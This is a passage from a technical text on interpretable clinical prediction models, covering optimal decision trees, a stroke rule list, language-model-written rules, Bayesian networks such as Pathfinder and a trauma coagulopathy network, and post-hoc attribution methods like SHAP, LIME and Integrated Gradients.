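The method for growing a tree is greedy, meaning that it picks the best question at each step without considering later ones. Imagine 100 patients, of whom half have atrial fibrillation and half take a blood thinner, with 25 patients in each of the four combinations. Those with atrial fibrillation and no blood thinner are all readmitted with strokes, those with a blood thinner and no atrial fibrillation are all readmitted with bleeding, and nobody else is readmitted. Asking only about atrial fibrillation doesn't help, because 25 of 50 patients are readmitted whether the answer is yes or no. The same is true of asking only about the drug. A greedy program would therefore choose any third question that lowered the impurity slightly, even though the first two together predict every readmission.

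Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, proved that for any limit on a tree's depth there are data on which greedy growing does little better than guessing while a method that looks ahead is almost always right. The gap is smaller on real data. In comparisons they cite, the best possible trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and up to 10 points more accurate on some datasets.

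GOSDT (Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) searches for the best tree as a whole. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, define the best tree as the one that minimises

share of patients misclassified + λ × number of leaves

As in RiskSLIM, the penalty keeps the model small. With λ = 0.02, an extra leaf must correct more than 2 errors per 100 patients to be worth adding. In the lactate example, a tree with no questions scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. Adding a question about lactate raises the score to 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, which is worse. Adding a second question, about age, cuts the errors to 9, and the score falls to 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15. A program that added one question at a time, and only if it lowered the score, would keep the tree with no questions and miss the better one.

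GOSDT searches the possible trees much as RiskSLIM searches point scores, using bounds to rule out most of them. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.15, and a partly built tree has three leaves and 12 errors in the leaves that the program won't split further. The errors add 0.12 to the tree's score and the leaves add 0.06, so any completed version will score at least 0.18. The program therefore discards this tree and every tree that could grow from it.

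Some errors are also unavoidable. If two patients have identical inputs but different outcomes, every tree misclassifies one of them, and counting such pairs raises the lower bound further. Splitting on lactate and then age leads to the same group of patients as splitting in the opposite order, so GOSDT stores the solution for each group and reuses it. The search ends when the lower bound meets the best score found, which proves that the tree with that score is optimal. If the user stops the search early, GOSDT reports the remaining gap between the two.

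Accuracy is a poor target for rare outcomes, since a tree that predicts survival for everyone is 97 percent accurate if 3 percent of patients die. GOSDT can optimise other targets, including a version of the AUROC. Its main limitation for health records is the number of inputs it can handle. Lin and colleagues say it easily handles tens of thousands of patients but works best with a small or medium number of features, so users must first shorten a list of tens of thousands of codes. Babbar and colleagues made the search over 100 times faster in many cases by looking ahead only when choosing the first few questions, where a bad choice does the most damage, and growing the rest of the tree greedily.

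Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees were on average both smaller and more accurate than greedy ones. Without a depth limit, greedy trees were as accurate but still larger. The main benefit of searching for an optimal tree is therefore that the result is easier to read.

### A rule list for stroke

A rule list is a decision tree with a single long branch. The reader works down a column of if-then rules and stops at the first one that applies. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) built a rule list as an alternative to the CHADS2 stroke score. They used insurance records of 12,586 people with atrial fibrillation, of whom 1,786 (14 percent) had a stroke in the year after diagnosis. The possible inputs were age, sex and 4,146 drugs and conditions.

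Their program first collected about 2,200 facts, or pairs of facts, that were common enough to be useful. It then looked for lists with a high probability given the data:

p(list | data) ∝ p(data | list) × p(list)

The first factor is high when each rule picks out patients who mostly had the same outcome. The second favors short lists, and the team set the preferred size at about three rules with one condition each. Starting from a random list, the program repeatedly tried moving, adding or removing a rule, usually for 50,000 steps. The team then chose a highly probable list of typical length. Each rule's risk is (strokes + 1)/(patients + 2), counting only patients to whom no earlier rule applied.

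| Rule, in order | Stroke risk within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Otherwise, earlier transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Otherwise, narrowed or blocked carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% |
| Otherwise, altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
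| Otherwise, aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

If the invented woman of 67 had atrial fibrillation and none of the conditions in the first five rules, her risk would be 4.6 percent, close to the 4.0 percent from CHADS2. Her diabetes and heart failure account for both of her CHADS2 points but make no difference in the rule list. It is also easy to overlook the word "otherwise", which means that the 16.0 percent risk for altered consciousness applies only to patients who match none of the four rules above it, not to everyone over 60 with that symptom.

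Letham and colleagues tested several methods by repeatedly training on four-fifths of the patients and predicting outcomes for the rest.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| CHADS2 | 0.721 |
| Greedy decision trees (two methods) | 0.704 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 |
| Logistic regression with a lasso penalty | 0.767 |
| Random forest | 0.774 |
| Average over many rule lists | 0.775 |

The rule list clearly did better than CHADS2 and the greedy trees, and it scored only 0.018 below the forest. However, it had an advantage over CHADS2 because it was trained and tested on the same insurance database. Its highest predicted risks are also far above the 18.2 percent that CHADS2 gives to patients with every risk factor. One possible reason is that insurance claims sometimes record an old stroke as a new one, which would make strokes look easier to predict than they are.

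### Rules written by a language model

A large language model can also write the rules. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, describe a system that produces a short Python program, either a tree of questions or a point score, in five steps:

1. Ordinary software summarises each input in the training data and its association with the outcome.
2. The language model receives the task description and the names of the inputs, and suggests a threshold and a medical reason for each input.
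3. The model uses both sets of information to write a first program, with a comment explaining each branch.
4. Software runs the program on the training patients and returns examples of its errors, including patients whom the latest edit got wrong. The model makes a small edit, such as changing one or two thresholds, and the cycle repeats.
5. Software compares all the saved versions on separate validation patients and keeps the best.

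The language model plays no part in predictions for new patients. In one example, the first program correctly identified about 95 percent of positive cases but only about 15 percent of negative ones. The software selected version 9, which had a better balance between the two rates.

Xu and colleagues predicted depression from blood measurements in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and an outcome in a private critical care database. Half the test patients in each dataset were positive, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

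| Accuracy on test patients | Biobank, 10 training patients | Biobank, 3,000 | Critical care, 10 | Critical care, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Heuristic Learning | 53.3% | 56.1% | 64.1% | 70.5% |
| Greedy decision tree | 52.4% | 59.1% | 53.7% | 65.7% |
| Optimised rule list (CORELS) | 47.8% | 59.8% | 50.9% | 71.3% |
| Additive model with pairs | 53.1% | 65.2% | 58.2% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 52.9% | 67.1% | 51.9% | 75.2% |

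The system did best on the critical care data with only ten training patients, where the language model's medical knowledge could make up for the lack of data. With 3,000 patients, the additive model was more accurate on both datasets and is also readable.

Xu and colleagues describe Medical Heuristic Learning as comparable to the strongest methods, but they rely mainly on the F-score. In a balanced test, a program that flags every patient gets an F-score of 0.667. Medical Heuristic Learning scored 0.621 with 3,000 Biobank patients.

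They also report that the system performed better than other models when one outcome was 50 times as common as the other in the training data. But the other models flagged patients only above a predicted risk of 50 percent, and adjusting that cut-off for the imbalance might have removed much of the difference. The rule programs output only yes or no, so nobody can check their calibration.

An auditor can read every rule and threshold in the finished program, work through a patient by hand, and compare each version with the one before. When hospitals change what they measure, the auditor can see from the edits how the rules changed in response. The medical reasons in the comments are weaker evidence, because the automatic checks cover matters such as syntax and function names and, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, don't establish whether a reason is correct.

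An auditor can recalculate each risk in the stroke list from patient counts, but a threshold suggested by a language model may have no traceable source. The choice of language model also affects how well the rules perform. On the Biobank data, rules from GPT-5.5 correctly identified 89.9 percent of positive cases and 19.2 percent of negative ones, while rules from Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified 71.5 percent of positive cases and 49.7 percent of negative ones.

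### Unstable trees and sudden jumps in risk

A small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. In the example of 100 patients, suppose that splitting on low blood pressure would give one group of 28 with 14 deaths and another of 72 with 6. The impurity would be 0.250, slightly higher than the 0.243 for lactate, so the tree asks about lactate first. Now suppose the laboratory corrects one result, and a patient who died turns out to have had normal lactate. The impurity for lactate rises to 0.255, and blood pressure becomes the first question. Every later question then applies to a different group of patients, so the rest of the tree may change as well.

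Searching for the best tree doesn't necessarily solve the problem of instability. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) reports that small disturbances in the training data affected optimal and greedy trees in similar ways. Bertsimas and Digalakis developed a way to train more stable trees in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023). In six healthcare case studies, stability improved by 38 percent on average, while predictive power fell by 4.6 percent. Rule lists may be more stable, since Letham and colleagues found that the lists from their five training runs shared many rules.

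After a decision tree is updated, an auditor can read both the old and new versions, which isn't possible with patient vectors. But a different first question in the new version doesn't necessarily mean that the patients have changed.

Thresholds also make the predicted risk jump. On the stroke list, a patient who matches none of the first five rules has a risk of 4.6 percent at age 70 and 8.7 percent at 71. In the lactate example, a tiny difference in a blood test can raise a patient's predicted risk from 7 percent to 50 percent. Doctors would not expect the real risk to change so abruptly. A tree can approximate a smooth curve with more cut-offs, but each one adds leaves.

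### Deep trees and ensembles

A tree with four levels of questions has at most 16 leaves, and one with ten levels can have 1,024. That is too many paths for an auditor to keep in mind, though a doctor can still follow ten questions for one patient. Babbar and colleagues cite research in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. For a given number of leaves, deep trees were easier than shallow ones, perhaps because deep trees are lopsided and many patients reach a leaf after a question or two.

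Random forests and boosted trees are usually more accurate than a single tree on health records, but they are not transparent. In a forest of 100 trees with ten levels each, one prediction can depend on 1,000 yes-or-no tests, and the trees may use different cut-offs for the same input. A doctor could read any one of the trees, but each contributes only a hundredth of the result. Reading a single boosted tree is even less informative, because each later tree corrects the earlier ones and doesn't predict a risk on its own.

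The additive pneumonia model also consisted of many small trees, yet people could read it. The trees for each curve used only one input, so the team could add up all the trees for age and draw the total as one line. The trees in an ordinary boosted model mix several inputs, so their sum can't be drawn as simply. Methods such as SHAP can divide a prediction among the inputs afterwards, but they don't make the calculation itself readable.

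Rule lists also lose their transparency when many are averaged. Averaging raised the AUROC for stroke from 0.756 to 0.775, but Letham and colleagues accept that the averaged model is no longer interpretable. They suggest showing the user several of the individual lists as example explanations, although no single list produced the prediction.

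## Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can estimate a patient's risk from whichever facts are available. With a decision tree or rule list, a doctor has to answer questions in a fixed order, so she can't continue past the first one she can't answer. For example, she can't use a tree that begins with lactate while the patient's blood sample is still at the laboratory. A regression has a similar problem because it requires a value for every input.

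A Bayesian network is a diagram with a table of probabilities for each variable. Every variable, such as a disease, a symptom or a test result, is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first, which is called its parent. Following the arrows can't lead back to the same node. A node's table lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

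Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, a technical memoir by a pioneer of these networks in medicine, gives the formula that combines the tables:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the joint probability, the chance that all the variables take these particular values at once. The formula holds only if the missing arrows are justified, which means that once we know the values of a node's parents, no other node gives further information about it, except possibly those reached by following the arrows from it.

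### A network for sepsis

Suppose a network has three nodes, with one arrow from sepsis to fever and another from sepsis to high lactate, and that 10 percent of a hospital's patients have sepsis. Fever occurs in 80 percent of patients with sepsis and 20 percent of those without it. High lactate occurs in 60 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of those without it. To find the probability that a patient with certain findings has sepsis, we multiply the matching entries in the network's probability tables, once for sepsis and once for no sepsis, then divide the sepsis product by the sum of both products.

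| Evidence | Sepsis | No sepsis | Probability of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Fever | 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.08/0.26 = 31% |
| Fever and high lactate | 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048 | 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 | 0.048/0.066 = 73% |
| Fever and normal lactate | 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032 | 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162 | 0.032/0.194 = 16% |

If the lactate result is missing, the rules of probability require adding the probabilities for its two possible results. For sepsis that gives 0.048 + 0.032 = 0.08, the same number as before lactate was included. A program can therefore leave out the lactate table without guessing a value, and the answer stays at 31 percent.

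But this ignores the possibility that the doctor skipped the test because they weren't very worried, so 31 percent may be too high. The developer could add a node for whether anyone ordered the test, and readers can see from the diagram whether that node is there.

The evidence is also easy to trace. The odds of sepsis start at 1 to 9. Fever is four times as common in septic patients as in others, so it multiplies the odds by 4. High lactate multiplies them by 6, which brings them to 24 to 9, a probability of 73 percent. If the doctor learns that the thermometer was faulty, she can take out the 4, which leaves odds of 6 to 9, or 40 percent. Taking logarithms would turn these multiplications into a sum like the one in logistic regression. But each number in the network is a frequency, such as the share of septic patients with fever, which a doctor can compare with a textbook.

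The diagram has no arrow between fever and lactate. This means that, among patients without sepsis, those with a fever are no more likely than the rest to have high lactate. A doctor might object that a seizure can cause both. She could ask for an arrow from fever to lactate, which gives the lactate table four rows instead of two:

| Patient | Chance of high lactate |
|---|---|
| Sepsis, fever | 0.65 |
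| Sepsis, no fever | 0.40 |
| No sepsis, fever | 0.30 |
| No sepsis, no fever | 0.05 |

Overall, high lactate is still present in 60 percent of septic patients and 10 percent of the others. But for a patient with both findings, the comparison is now 0.08 × 0.65 = 0.052 against 0.18 × 0.30 = 0.054, so the probability of sepsis falls from 73 to 49 percent. The original network gave the higher probability because it treated the two findings as independent evidence when they partly overlapped.

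### Where the arrows and tables come from

An expert can draw the diagram by ordering the variables and deciding which earlier ones each variable depends on. A poor order clutters the diagram with extra arrows. Heckerman's five-variable network for detecting credit card fraud needs four arrows in one order and ten in the reverse order. He recommends drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects instead, because people find causes easy to think about and the resulting diagram usually has few arrows.

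A program can also learn the arrows from patient records. One common method, hill climbing, adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time and keeps any change that improves a score. The score typically rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra table entries. Once the arrows are in place, the program can fill in the tables by counting patients. Many developers have experts choose the arrows and use data to fill in the tables.

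Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in a node's probability table, so a node with ten such parents has 1,024 rows. A hospital with 600 past patients would have less than one patient per row on average. Developers can reduce the 1,024 numbers to ten by assuming that each cause acts separately. If ten diseases can each produce a fever, and disease i does so with probability qᵢ, then the chance that a patient with several of them has no fever is the product of (1 − qᵢ) over the diseases the patient has. According to lecture slides by the computer scientist Daphne Koller, simplification reduced the number of parameters in CPCS, a large diagnostic network, from 133,931,430 to 8,254.

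### Pathfinder and lymph-node disease

In the early 1980s, many AI researchers thought probability was impractical for large diagnostic problems because it required too many numbers. Pathfinder, which a team from Stanford and the University of Southern California began building in 1983, helped change their minds. It assists pathologists who examine lymph-node tissue under a microscope. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which, for certain diseases, experts had to change up to 65 percent of general pathologists' diagnoses.

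The pathologist enters a few findings into Pathfinder and receives a list of diseases with their probabilities. In one consultation, the user reported that follicles (round clusters of cells) filled more than 90 percent of the tissue and described their arrangement. Pathfinder recommended looking next for monocytoid cells, and displayed bars showing how each possible answer would change the relative probabilities of the two leading diseases. The cells were prominent, which left only the early phase of AIDS as a possible diagnosis.

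The first version assumed that all findings were independent once the disease was known. The team knew this was wrong, since in certain diseases abundant follicles make damage to the neighbouring tissue much more likely. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) reports that his first attempt to draw the full network with Bharat Nathwani, the project's pathologist, failed because there were over 60 diseases and over 100 findings. He then wrote software that let Nathwani compare two diseases at a time in small diagrams, which it merged into a large one. Nathwani could also group diseases that a finding didn't distinguish and give one set of probabilities for the whole group, so he had to estimate 13,736 probabilities out of 74,854.

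Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared the two versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A less specialised pathologist entered the findings. Nathwani then rated both lists of probabilities on a scale of 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them. The full network scored about 1 point higher on average, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). It took 85 hours to build, compared with 48 for the simpler version, but the extra work was worthwhile according to a separate analysis of the value to patients.

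The ratings measure how well each version reproduced Nathwani's opinion, not whether it was right. The full network did clearly better in 12 cases, and the additional arrows contributed to the improvement in eight. The pathologist had entered findings that depended on each other in only three of those eight. In the other five, the arrows had helped Nathwani give better probabilities, because he found it easier to judge the colour of a cell after specifying what kind of cell it was.

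The full network did clearly worse in three cases, one of them because of a maintenance error. When an expert changes a probability from zero to a positive value, other tables may need new rows, and the team had not kept the tables consistent. Pathologists nevertheless used a commercial version, Intellipath, for both diagnosis and teaching.

### Predicting when injured patients' blood won't clot

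A group at Queen Mary University of London built a Bayesian network for trauma-induced coagulopathy, in which a badly injured patient's blood fails to clot properly. Early treatment with blood products can save these patients but may harm others, and standard clotting tests are too slow to guide it.

*Early identification of Trauma-Induced Coagulopathy* (Perkins, Yet and colleagues) bases its network's arrows on published research, which identifies five causes of the condition: poor blood supply to the tissues, tissue injury, acidic blood, low body temperature and dilution of the blood by fluids. Some of these are not directly observable, so the network infers them from 14 facts available during the first examination, such as heart rate and blood pressure. The group's earlier paper, *Not just data* (Yet, Perkins and colleagues, 2014), describes its approach to such hidden causes, which uses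 repeated expert reviews to work out how the causes relate to the data.

The tables came from the records of 600 patients at the Royal London Hospital. The records didn't contain the hidden causes, so the program estimated them from the current tables, used those estimates to improve the tables, and repeated the process. Doctors reviewed the incorrect predictions and changed the diagram only if they found published evidence for the change.

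The network's AUROC was 0.93 in these patients, 0.96 in 373 later patients at the same hospital, and 0.93 in 118 patients in Oxford and Cologne. The last figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.0, because only 15 of the 118 patients had the condition. Predictions were well calibrated. About 40 percent of all patients had no recorded temperature, and the team did not fill in missing values when testing the network. Leaving out all three blood gas measurements, the strongest individual predictors, lowered the AUROC only from 0.95 to 0.94.

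Perkins and colleagues could also explain many of the errors. Patients with catastrophic head injuries and no major injury elsewhere accounted for over 80 percent of the missed cases. Researchers don't fully understand how such injuries disturb clotting, so the published causes in the diagram couldn't explain these cases. Some false alarms were assault victims with minor injuries who had exerted themselves so hard that their blood had become acidic, as it does after heavy bleeding. A doctor who knows about these two groups can give the prediction less weight for patients in them.

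The developers of a rival five-item yes-or-no score, based on a simplified regression, objected that a network with 14 inputs was too complex for an emergency. Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues (2024) replied for the London group, in *Bayesian networks may allow better performance and usability than logistic regression*, that the network doesn't need all 14. In a small prospective evaluation, its AUROC was 0.77 within seconds of the patient's arrival, 0.84 within 3 minutes and 0.87 within 6 to 15 minutes, as more results came in.

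This is a good answer to the complaint about speed. The claim of greater accuracy is weaker. It is based on comparing the network's 0.93 with the rival score's 0.83, but these figures come from different patients, and the rival score also reached 0.93 in its own prospective test on 230 patients. The network scored 0.87 in the emergency room, lower than in any of its earlier tests.

### Two networks from 2026

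A network's accuracy depends on how much its experts know. In *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians* (2026), Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues predicted how long patients whose cancer had spread to the brain would live after Gamma Knife radiosurgery, a form of precisely targeted radiation. The team used a hill-climbing program to draft the diagram, which a neurosurgeon corrected and four other physicians checked. They estimated the network's probability tables from about 1,390 patients, then tested it on 350 others, for whom six neurosurgeons also made predictions.

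The network's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 14.9 months. This was worse than all six neurosurgeons, whose errors ranged from 13.0 to 14.4 months. Predicting the average survival for every patient would have given a smaller error. A random forest had an error of 10.8 months, although the team measured this by cross-validation instead of on the same 350 patients. By mean absolute error, which weights misses in proportion to their size, the network was within the neurosurgeons' range.

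Both the network and the neurosurgeons badly underestimated survival for patients who lived unusually long. Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that current clinical knowledge lacks some factor that would identify these patients. But the network had few variables and sorted survival times into only a few ranges, so some of its errors may have come from its design. Such a network should also be used cautiously as a second opinion, because it may fail on the same patients as the doctor.

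The other network uses US health survey data to estimate the probability that a patient has allergic sensitisation, meaning antibodies to a common allergen in the blood. According to *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, the network can give a 34-year-old man with mild nasal symptoms and no antibody test a 47 percent probability based on his age and sex alone. Race had no arrow to any other variable, so entering a patient's race did not change the prediction.

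An auditor can see from the diagram that there is no arrow between race and sensitisation, whereas finding out whether a patient vector encodes race takes experiments. But the missing arrow doesn't prove that race and sensitisation are unrelated. The developers used a score that penalises additional table entries, so it can reject an arrow for a weak but real association. Other variables in a network can also stand in for race.

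### Arrows that are not causes

Data often can't determine which way an arrow should point. If we keep only sepsis and fever from the earlier example and reverse the arrow, the new tables show that 26 percent of patients have a fever, and that sepsis occurs in 30.8 percent of those with a fever and 2.7 percent of those without. The probability of having both is 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.08, as before, and the probabilities of the other three combinations also match, so no number of records of sepsis and fever alone could show that sepsis causes fever and not the reverse.

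Some patterns in the data suggest which way an arrow points. If two variables are unrelated overall but related among patients with the same value of a third, both arrows probably point to the third. This inference can be wrong if a common cause is missing from the data. Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, note that causal relationships, such as those between drugs and side effects, are hard to detect in the observational data that most networks use.

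The direction of the arrows doesn't matter for prediction alone, because two diagrams with the same joint probabilities give every patient the same risk. But a doctor who uses the arrows to decide what to treat makes the same mistake as one who reads a regression weight as an effect. Medical knowledge can settle the direction of some arrows, and the London group published the evidence for each part of its diagram online. *Federated causal discovery in medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a similar check, in which clinicians compared a learned network's causal pathways with earlier research. However, a diagram that agrees with the literature will also contain any mistakes the literature makes about those pathways.

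### What a reader can inspect

A large network is hard to follow, even if each table is clear. Evidence can travel through many nodes, and against the direction of the arrows. Suppose sepsis and seizures can both raise lactate. For a patient with high lactate, learning that she has just had a seizure lowers the probability of sepsis, although no arrow joins seizures and sepsis. Doctors reason this way too, but they can't work out such effects by eye in a network with a hundred nodes. The software can show how the risk changes when one finding is removed, which helps with a single patient but doesn't give an auditor an overview of the model.

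| | Regression or point score | Decision tree or rule list | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following one prediction | Add up the contributions | Answer a short series of questions | Multiply table entries, by hand only in small networks |
| Missing result | Needs a substitute value | Needs a special rule | Leaves it out |
| What an expert can challenge | Inputs and weights | Questions and cut-offs | Arrows, missing arrows and table entries |
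| Main trap for the reader | Correlated inputs share weight arbitrarily | A small change in the data can alter every question | Arrows look like causes |

The tables make it easier to audit a hospital's updates to its model. Adding furosemide to a regression can change the weight on heart failure. In a network where an arrow runs from heart failure to furosemide, the drug gets its own table and the existing tables can stay as they were, so an auditor can see which piece of medical knowledge changed. This no longer works if the developers have a program relearn all the arrows, since a different diagram may fit the new data about as well.

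A point score is easier for a doctor to use at the bedside than a Bayesian network. A doctor can memorise the six items of the seizure score 2HELPS2B but needs a computer for the London network, which has 14 inputs and five hidden causes. The network is most useful when results arrive at different times or when the user wants one model for several questions, such as which disease a patient has and which test to do next.

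### Few networks in routine use

Hospitals have adopted very few published Bayesian networks. Kyrimi and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to 2018 and narrowed 3,810 papers to 116, which described 111 systems. They found little evidence that clinicians used any of them in practice. The barriers they identified were poor data, clinicians' resistance to new technology, models that clinicians didn't find credible, no proof of an effect on care, inadequate accuracy, and no evidence that a model worked elsewhere. This record shows that a readable diagram is not enough to get a model into use, but it is not strong evidence against networks in particular, because most of these barriers would also hinder an opaque model.

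The search may have missed some systems because companies don't always publish what they use, but more recent papers describe similar gaps. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends Bayesian networks for intensive care but says that prospective studies must still test their effect in practice. It also does not settle how high the probability of sepsis should be before staff act. Perkins and colleagues had not tested whether their network changed doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes.

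Another obstacle is the work of building a network, which language models may reduce. *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network* (2025) describes a web service that searches medical documents and suggests variables and arrows for clinicians to accept or reject. The user study included only four clinicians, so it provides little evidence on whether the resulting networks would be more accurate or more likely to be used in patient care.

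## Explaining an opaque representation after training

The transparent models described so far replace the learned representation. Another option is to keep the encoder, along with any accuracy it adds, and work out after training what its predictions depend on. Attribution methods do this by dividing one patient's prediction among the codes and test results in the record. Sparse autoencoders try to break the patient vector into parts that people can name.

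Attribution is much more common in research on health records. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviewed 76 studies that used general-purpose methods to explain models after training. Of these, 63 used an attribution method called SHAP.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction among the model's inputs. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a profit among the partners who earned it. Each input's share, called its Shapley value, is the average change in the prediction from adding that input, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

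Suppose a model has two inputs, and a patient has both heart failure and high creatinine.

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the average prediction) | 12% |
| Heart failure only | 24% |
| High creatinine only | 18% |
| Both | 40% |

If the program adds heart failure first, the risk rises from 12 to 24 percent, or 12 points. If it adds heart failure second, the risk rises from 18 to 40 percent, or 22 points. The Shapley value is the average of the two:

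φ(heart failure) = ½[v(heart failure) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(both) − v(creatinine)] = 17 points

Here v is the predicted risk given the inputs available to the model. The same calculation gives creatinine 11 points, and the two values add up to 28 points, the difference between 12 and 40 percent. But 10 of the 28 points arise only when a patient has both conditions, and the values don't show this because SHAP splits those 10 points equally between the two.

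With 20 inputs, there are over a million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so programs usually rely on samples and approximations. Most trained models can't run with an input missing, so the programs usually replace unknown inputs with values from other patients, and the choice of patients can change the answer completely.

A hypothetical model predicts a risk of 40 percent for patients with heart failure and 10 percent for everyone else. Furosemide prescriptions are also an input but don't affect its predictions. A fifth of patients have heart failure, and only they take furosemide, all of them, so the average prediction is 16 percent. For a patient with both, SHAP divides the 24-point difference from that average between the two inputs. If it fills in withheld inputs with values from random patients, heart failure gets all 24 points. If it uses only patients who match on the known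 inputs, the prescription reveals the heart failure, and each input gets 12. The first result describes the model's calculation and the second describes how informative each input is, but a doctor who sees only a bar chart can't tell which one it shows.

Attribution also needs inputs that readers can interpret. Applying SHAP to a regression on a patient vector might show that the 212th entry added 9 points to the prediction, but readers wouldn't know what that entry means. A useful explanation has to trace the prediction back through the encoder to the patient's record.

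### LIME and attention weights

LIME, which 8 of the 76 studies used, fits a simple model to the opaque model's predictions around one patient. It works in four steps:

1. The program creates many variants of the patient's record by changing some of the inputs.
2. It runs the opaque model on each variant.
3. It gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original record.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted predictions and presents that model's weights as the explanation.

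In symbols, the last step looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]²

where f is the opaque model, x′ is a variant, and π(x′) is its closeness to the patient. The user has to decide how quickly π falls with distance. Suppose the opaque model predicts a risk of 10 percent up to the age of 70 and 30 percent after that, and the patient is 66. If LIME considers only ages from 63 to 69, age gets a weight of zero. If it considers ages from 50 to 82, age appears to be an important risk factor. Both answers are correct for the range they cover, so a reader needs to know the range. Among all the studies that used SHAP or LIME, Caterson and colleagues found only one that reported settings of this kind.

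Attention weights take less computation to obtain, because a transformer already calculates them. For each event in a record, the network takes a weighted average of information from the events it can draw on, with weights that add up to 1. Researchers often display these weights as a heat map. But a large weight doesn't show whether an event raised or lowered the risk. After the first layer, the information at each position is also a mixture from several events, so a high weight on a furosemide prescription may reflect information from another event in the record. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, cite earlier evidence that attention weights can be poorly correlated with a model's output.

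### A 2026 transformer with attributions

*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) describes BERT-LER, a transformer for coded records with an explanation method attached. The team, based mainly at the drug company Sanofi, trained it on about half of a dataset of 75 million patients. Unlike Deep Patient, BERT-LER receives the results of laboratory tests as well as the fact that they took place. Each result is placed in one of ten bands, from the lowest tenth of patients to the highest. The team then adapted the model to several tasks, including predicting which adults with controlled asthma would have uncontrolled asthma in the following year.

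The explanations come from Integrated Gradients, a method that compares the patient's real input with a neutral baseline, in this case a list of zeros. The program moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and records how strongly the prediction responds to each input along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, F is the prediction, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. If F is x₁ times x₂, and both inputs go from 0 to 1, the response to x₁ is α at each point. The average of α along the path is ½, so each input gets half the credit. Du and colleagues preferred this method to SHAP because SHAP needs more model runs as the record gets longer, whereas the computation Integrated Gradients needs depends on the number of steps.

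The result for one patient is the record with each entry shaded by its contribution. Across all patients, the entries that contributed most to predicted loss of control included codes for asthma severity, quick-relief inhalers and obesity, all known risk factors. The same inhaler can appear under several drug codes, so a reader has to add up their contributions to get the inhaler's total.

The laboratory entries are harder to interpret. When Du and colleagues removed the test results but kept a record of which tests were done, the AUROC fell only from 0.682 to 0.676. An explanation that credits a creatinine test may therefore largely reflect a clinician's decision to order it. They acknowledge this problem and advise readers to treat the laboratory findings as hypotheses.

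Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was also near the top of the list, even though the study excluded patients with evidence of COPD before the prediction date. There may be an innocent reason, such as a stray code that did not meet the exclusion criteria. Someone reading the list can notice the code and ask how it got in, but could not do so from a patient vector.

Du and colleagues checked the explanations mainly against the medical literature and two other models, and say they did not formally test whether the explanations were faithful or stable. This matters because an explanation can match what doctors already believe even if the network used something else, and doctors are least likely to question an explanation that matches their beliefs.

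### Objections and replies

Rudin objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some patients. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, the reader doesn't know which 10 percent of cases it gets wrong.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions using inputs the model never used. Rudin imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so an explanation based on race could approximate the model's predictions fairly well, even though the model doesn't use race. She proposes calling such explanations "summaries of predictions".

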